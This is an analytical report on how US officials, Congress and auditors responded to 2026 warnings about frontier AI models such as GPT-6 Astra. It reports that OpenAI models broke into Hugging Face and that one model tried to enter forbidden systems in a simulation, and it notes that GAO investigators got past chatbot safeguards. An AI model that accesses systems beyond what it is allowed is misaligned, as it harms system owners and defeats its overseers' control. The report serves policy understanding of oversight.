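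Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after the briefing, companies still wanted to know how to start a review, how long it would take, who would examine their models and what the government hoped to learn. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the document. Semafor's sources expected it to resemble the evaluations the government was already running, so it may have changed less than the deadline and briefing suggest.

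### Five weeks with Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first big test of the new arrangement. In the last week of July, about five weeks before the model's release, Altman went to Washington and demonstrated it live for regulators. *OpenAI向美国监管机构演示新一代"Astra"AI模型*, 鲍's Chinese summary of The Information's story, describes the main attraction as several AI agents working together on long, complicated tasks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had said beforehand that some of the meetings would cover the effects on jobs, according to Exame's *OpenAI apresentará novos modelos de IA ao governo Trump* (2026).

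The demonstration came too early to include the most important finding. On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. It published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the company's rules, a model is "critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a general instruction. No earlier OpenAI model had been rated above "High".

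The public, and any agency that had not heard privately, had 27 days' warning before the release on 3 September (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", but did not say whether OpenAI had also shared the test results.

OpenAI itself took most of the known action. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated its test environments and monitored the model's reasoning for dangerous actions. By 1 September it had confirmed the "critical" rating, and it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the company's own measurements. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the harmful requests in a set of attempts to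 trick it, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, with the usual safeguards off, Sol tried to get into forbidden systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

In its account of the delays, OpenAI credits its Preparedness Framework and does not mention the government. The framework, first published in December 2023, sets out levels of danger and the protections each one requires. It resembles the plans with stated triggers that Mengesha wants companies to file with a public authority, except that OpenAI wrote the plan, judged whether a trigger had been met and could change both the plan and its triggers. Anthropic had a similar promise to pause training but dropped it in February 2026, arguing that the world might be less safe if it stopped alone.

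The government examined Astra before its release. Altman called the review productive and said that although nobody had made OpenAI take part, "we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't know what officials tested or whether any agency used the 27 days to repair its own networks. Unlike Fable, Astra was not abruptly withdrawn after its launch. That could mean the review worked, or only that no outside researcher phoned the White House with an alarming result.

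### The office that hears the warnings

Anyone who warns the US government about a model will eventually depend on CAISSI to check the warning. According to the Associated Press story, CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That would not cover both the coordinating office that researchers proposed in 2024 and two laboratory trials a year like the one with novice biologists.

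CAISSI also lacks a permanent head. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been running both organisations. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the President might bring it more attention and money, which is possible because it has little of either.

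Testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the AP that testers using earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an AI agent had booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't check every step can miss a serious mistake along the way. An agency would need more people to check every step for each new model, and CAISI has been losing staff.

Responsibility is also now split among more senior officials and agencies. The NSA decides which models the framework covers. In June the Commerce Department questioned the limits on GPT-5.6 that White House offices had requested. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. A developer with an urgent finding now has more offices to contact than in 2024, when researchers complained that there were none, but it may be no clearer which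 one to choose.

### Congress

Members of Congress have been warned repeatedly. Jack Clark gave them tutorials before ChatGPT, Altman and Dario Amodei testified to them in 2023, and Altman discussed his coming models with them in July 2026. Altman has said that after his testimony he expected a basic law on advanced AI. He thinks one reason Congress has not passed one is that the technology changes too fast.

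The events of the summer gave Congress a more specific warning than any testimony had. On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House published a letter asking its leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They pointed out that OpenAI had taken about a week to learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so Congress could not rely on what companies chose to report. Ted Lieu, who had wanted to know the specific threat before legislating, signed it. The House was about to leave for a recess lasting through the midterm elections, and the Speaker sent members home a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026).

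By early December, with Democrats about to take control, Congress had several bills but no agreement. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists proposals for safety standards, independent evaluations, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch". Members disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws, and even about whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. Congress does not lack information. California and New York passed reporting laws using much the same public evidence, and members of Congress who disagree about state powers would still disagree after the best briefing OpenAI could give.

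### Auditors who needed no developer

In November 2026 Congress received a warning from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for it. At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, GAO investigators had spent part of the spring covertly testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which they chose because surveys and web traffic showed that people used them widely. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about attacking the electricity grid.

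All four products refused some requests, and some suspended the investigators' accounts. The investigators still got around the safeguards on every one in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts and visiting sites, they judged the resulting plans largely viable. Little of the information was new, and some of it was wrong, but the GAO was concerned that work that might have taken weeks or months took hours, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

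The evidence has limits, most of which the GAO accepts. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance, and that the tests do not support a ranking of the products. The investigators also combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, so OpenAI asked which details came from which source. The results may not hold for novices, because the investigators were professionals. In the biology trial, novices with chatbots did little better than novices without them.

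Officials can run a test of this kind without anyone's permission, and the company cannot choose what they see. But testing can only begin once a product is on sale. The GAO dated its report 16 October, and it became public on 18 November, at least five months after the tests. Google replied that its tested models were out of date. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and Astra, and Anthropic had released Fable 5. The findings are therefore more useful for deciding whether safeguards in general can be trusted than for preparing for a particular model.

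Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January and has promised that one of its first hearings will be on AI. Unusually among these cases, she both commissioned the warning and will have the power to hold witnesses to account over it, but a hearing would still have to lead to a measure that works.

### What went with action

| Warning | Who heard it | Time before launch | What the government did | Did it last? |
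|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's report, March 2021 | Congress and the President | 21 months before ChatGPT | Funded chip factories, among other steps | Yes, as law |
| GPT-4 preview, February 2023 | Commerce secretary | About a month | Nothing known before the launch | Nothing to last |
| ChatGPT and the public debate, 2022–23 | White House | None | Voluntary commitments; order on test results | Order revoked after 448 days |
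| Mythos briefings, spring 2026 | Senior US officials | Up to about four weeks | Called in bank chiefs; June order and testing framework | Framework in use by September, but secret |
| GPT-5.6 briefings, June 2026 | White House offices | Not public | Limited the launch to about 20 customers | 13 days |
| Astra demonstration and warning, July–August 2026 | Regulators, White House, Congress | About five weeks; 27 days | Reviewed the model | Too early to tell |
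| GAO tests, published November 2026 | Congress | None | Planned a hearing | Too early to tell |

The length of the notice explains little about which warnings governments acted on. Officials had roughly a month's notice of GPT-4, Mythos and Astra. Nothing visible happened with GPT-4. With Mythos, the Treasury secretary summoned the country's largest banks, and with Astra, the government carried out a review it had already planned.

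Demonstrations have a mixed record. Rocco Casagrande's box of test tubes came before an order on DNA screening, and Mythos had found real flaws in software that governments use. Raimondo and the regulators who met Altman in July also saw live demonstrations, with little visible result. The difference is probably that the test tubes and the software flaws showed a danger to something officials were responsible for, while the GPT-4 and Astra previews seem to have been closer to product demonstrations. This explanation rests on only four cases, and knowing how they turned out makes it easy to sort them too neatly.

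Giving a named office a deadline helped in two of three cases. OSTP wrote the first DNA-screening framework in six months, and the agencies in the June 2026 order finished theirs in 60 days. But OSTP was 15 months late with the replacement for its framework, after most of the people who had worked on it had left.

Governments acted quickly when they already had the legal power to do so. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 three days after its launch because it already controlled exports, and Biden could demand test results under a 1950 law. But quick action could still be wrong, as the Fable order showed, and these measures did not last. Lutnick withdrew the controls on Fable after 18 days, and Trump removed Biden's reporting duty in an afternoon. The only measure in the table that has lasted for years is an Act of Congress, which takes the longest to get.

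Political priority fits more of the cases than any other explanation. Biden's staff met several times a week on AI in the spring of 2023, while Trump's staff dismissed the subject in 2025. But this explanation is close to circular, because the usual evidence that leaders cared is that they acted. Vance's speech in Paris is better evidence, since he gave it long before the inaction it would explain. A warning can also make a subject a priority. The Trump administration mocked safety testing in 2025 but revived it within two months of Mythos. In mid-September 2026 Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", but by the end of the month he had signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of the leading companies. The AP connects his change of course to the resignation of an Anthropic employee, who had no official standing and gave no notice to anybody.

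With so few cases, any of these patterns could be due to chance. Suppose governments acted on four of eight warnings, and four of the eight had some feature. The probability that they would act on exactly those four by chance is one in 70. With one exception on each side, the probability of a match at least that close is 17 in 70, or nearly one in four, and every feature discussed here has at least one exception. The cases are also not independent, because Mythos led to the June order, the framework and probably the treatment of GPT-5.6.

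The record also leaves out warnings that nobody made public. If a company privately told an agency about a danger and the agency fixed it, neither would have had much reason to announce it. An agency that mishandled a warning would have had even less reason to disclose it.
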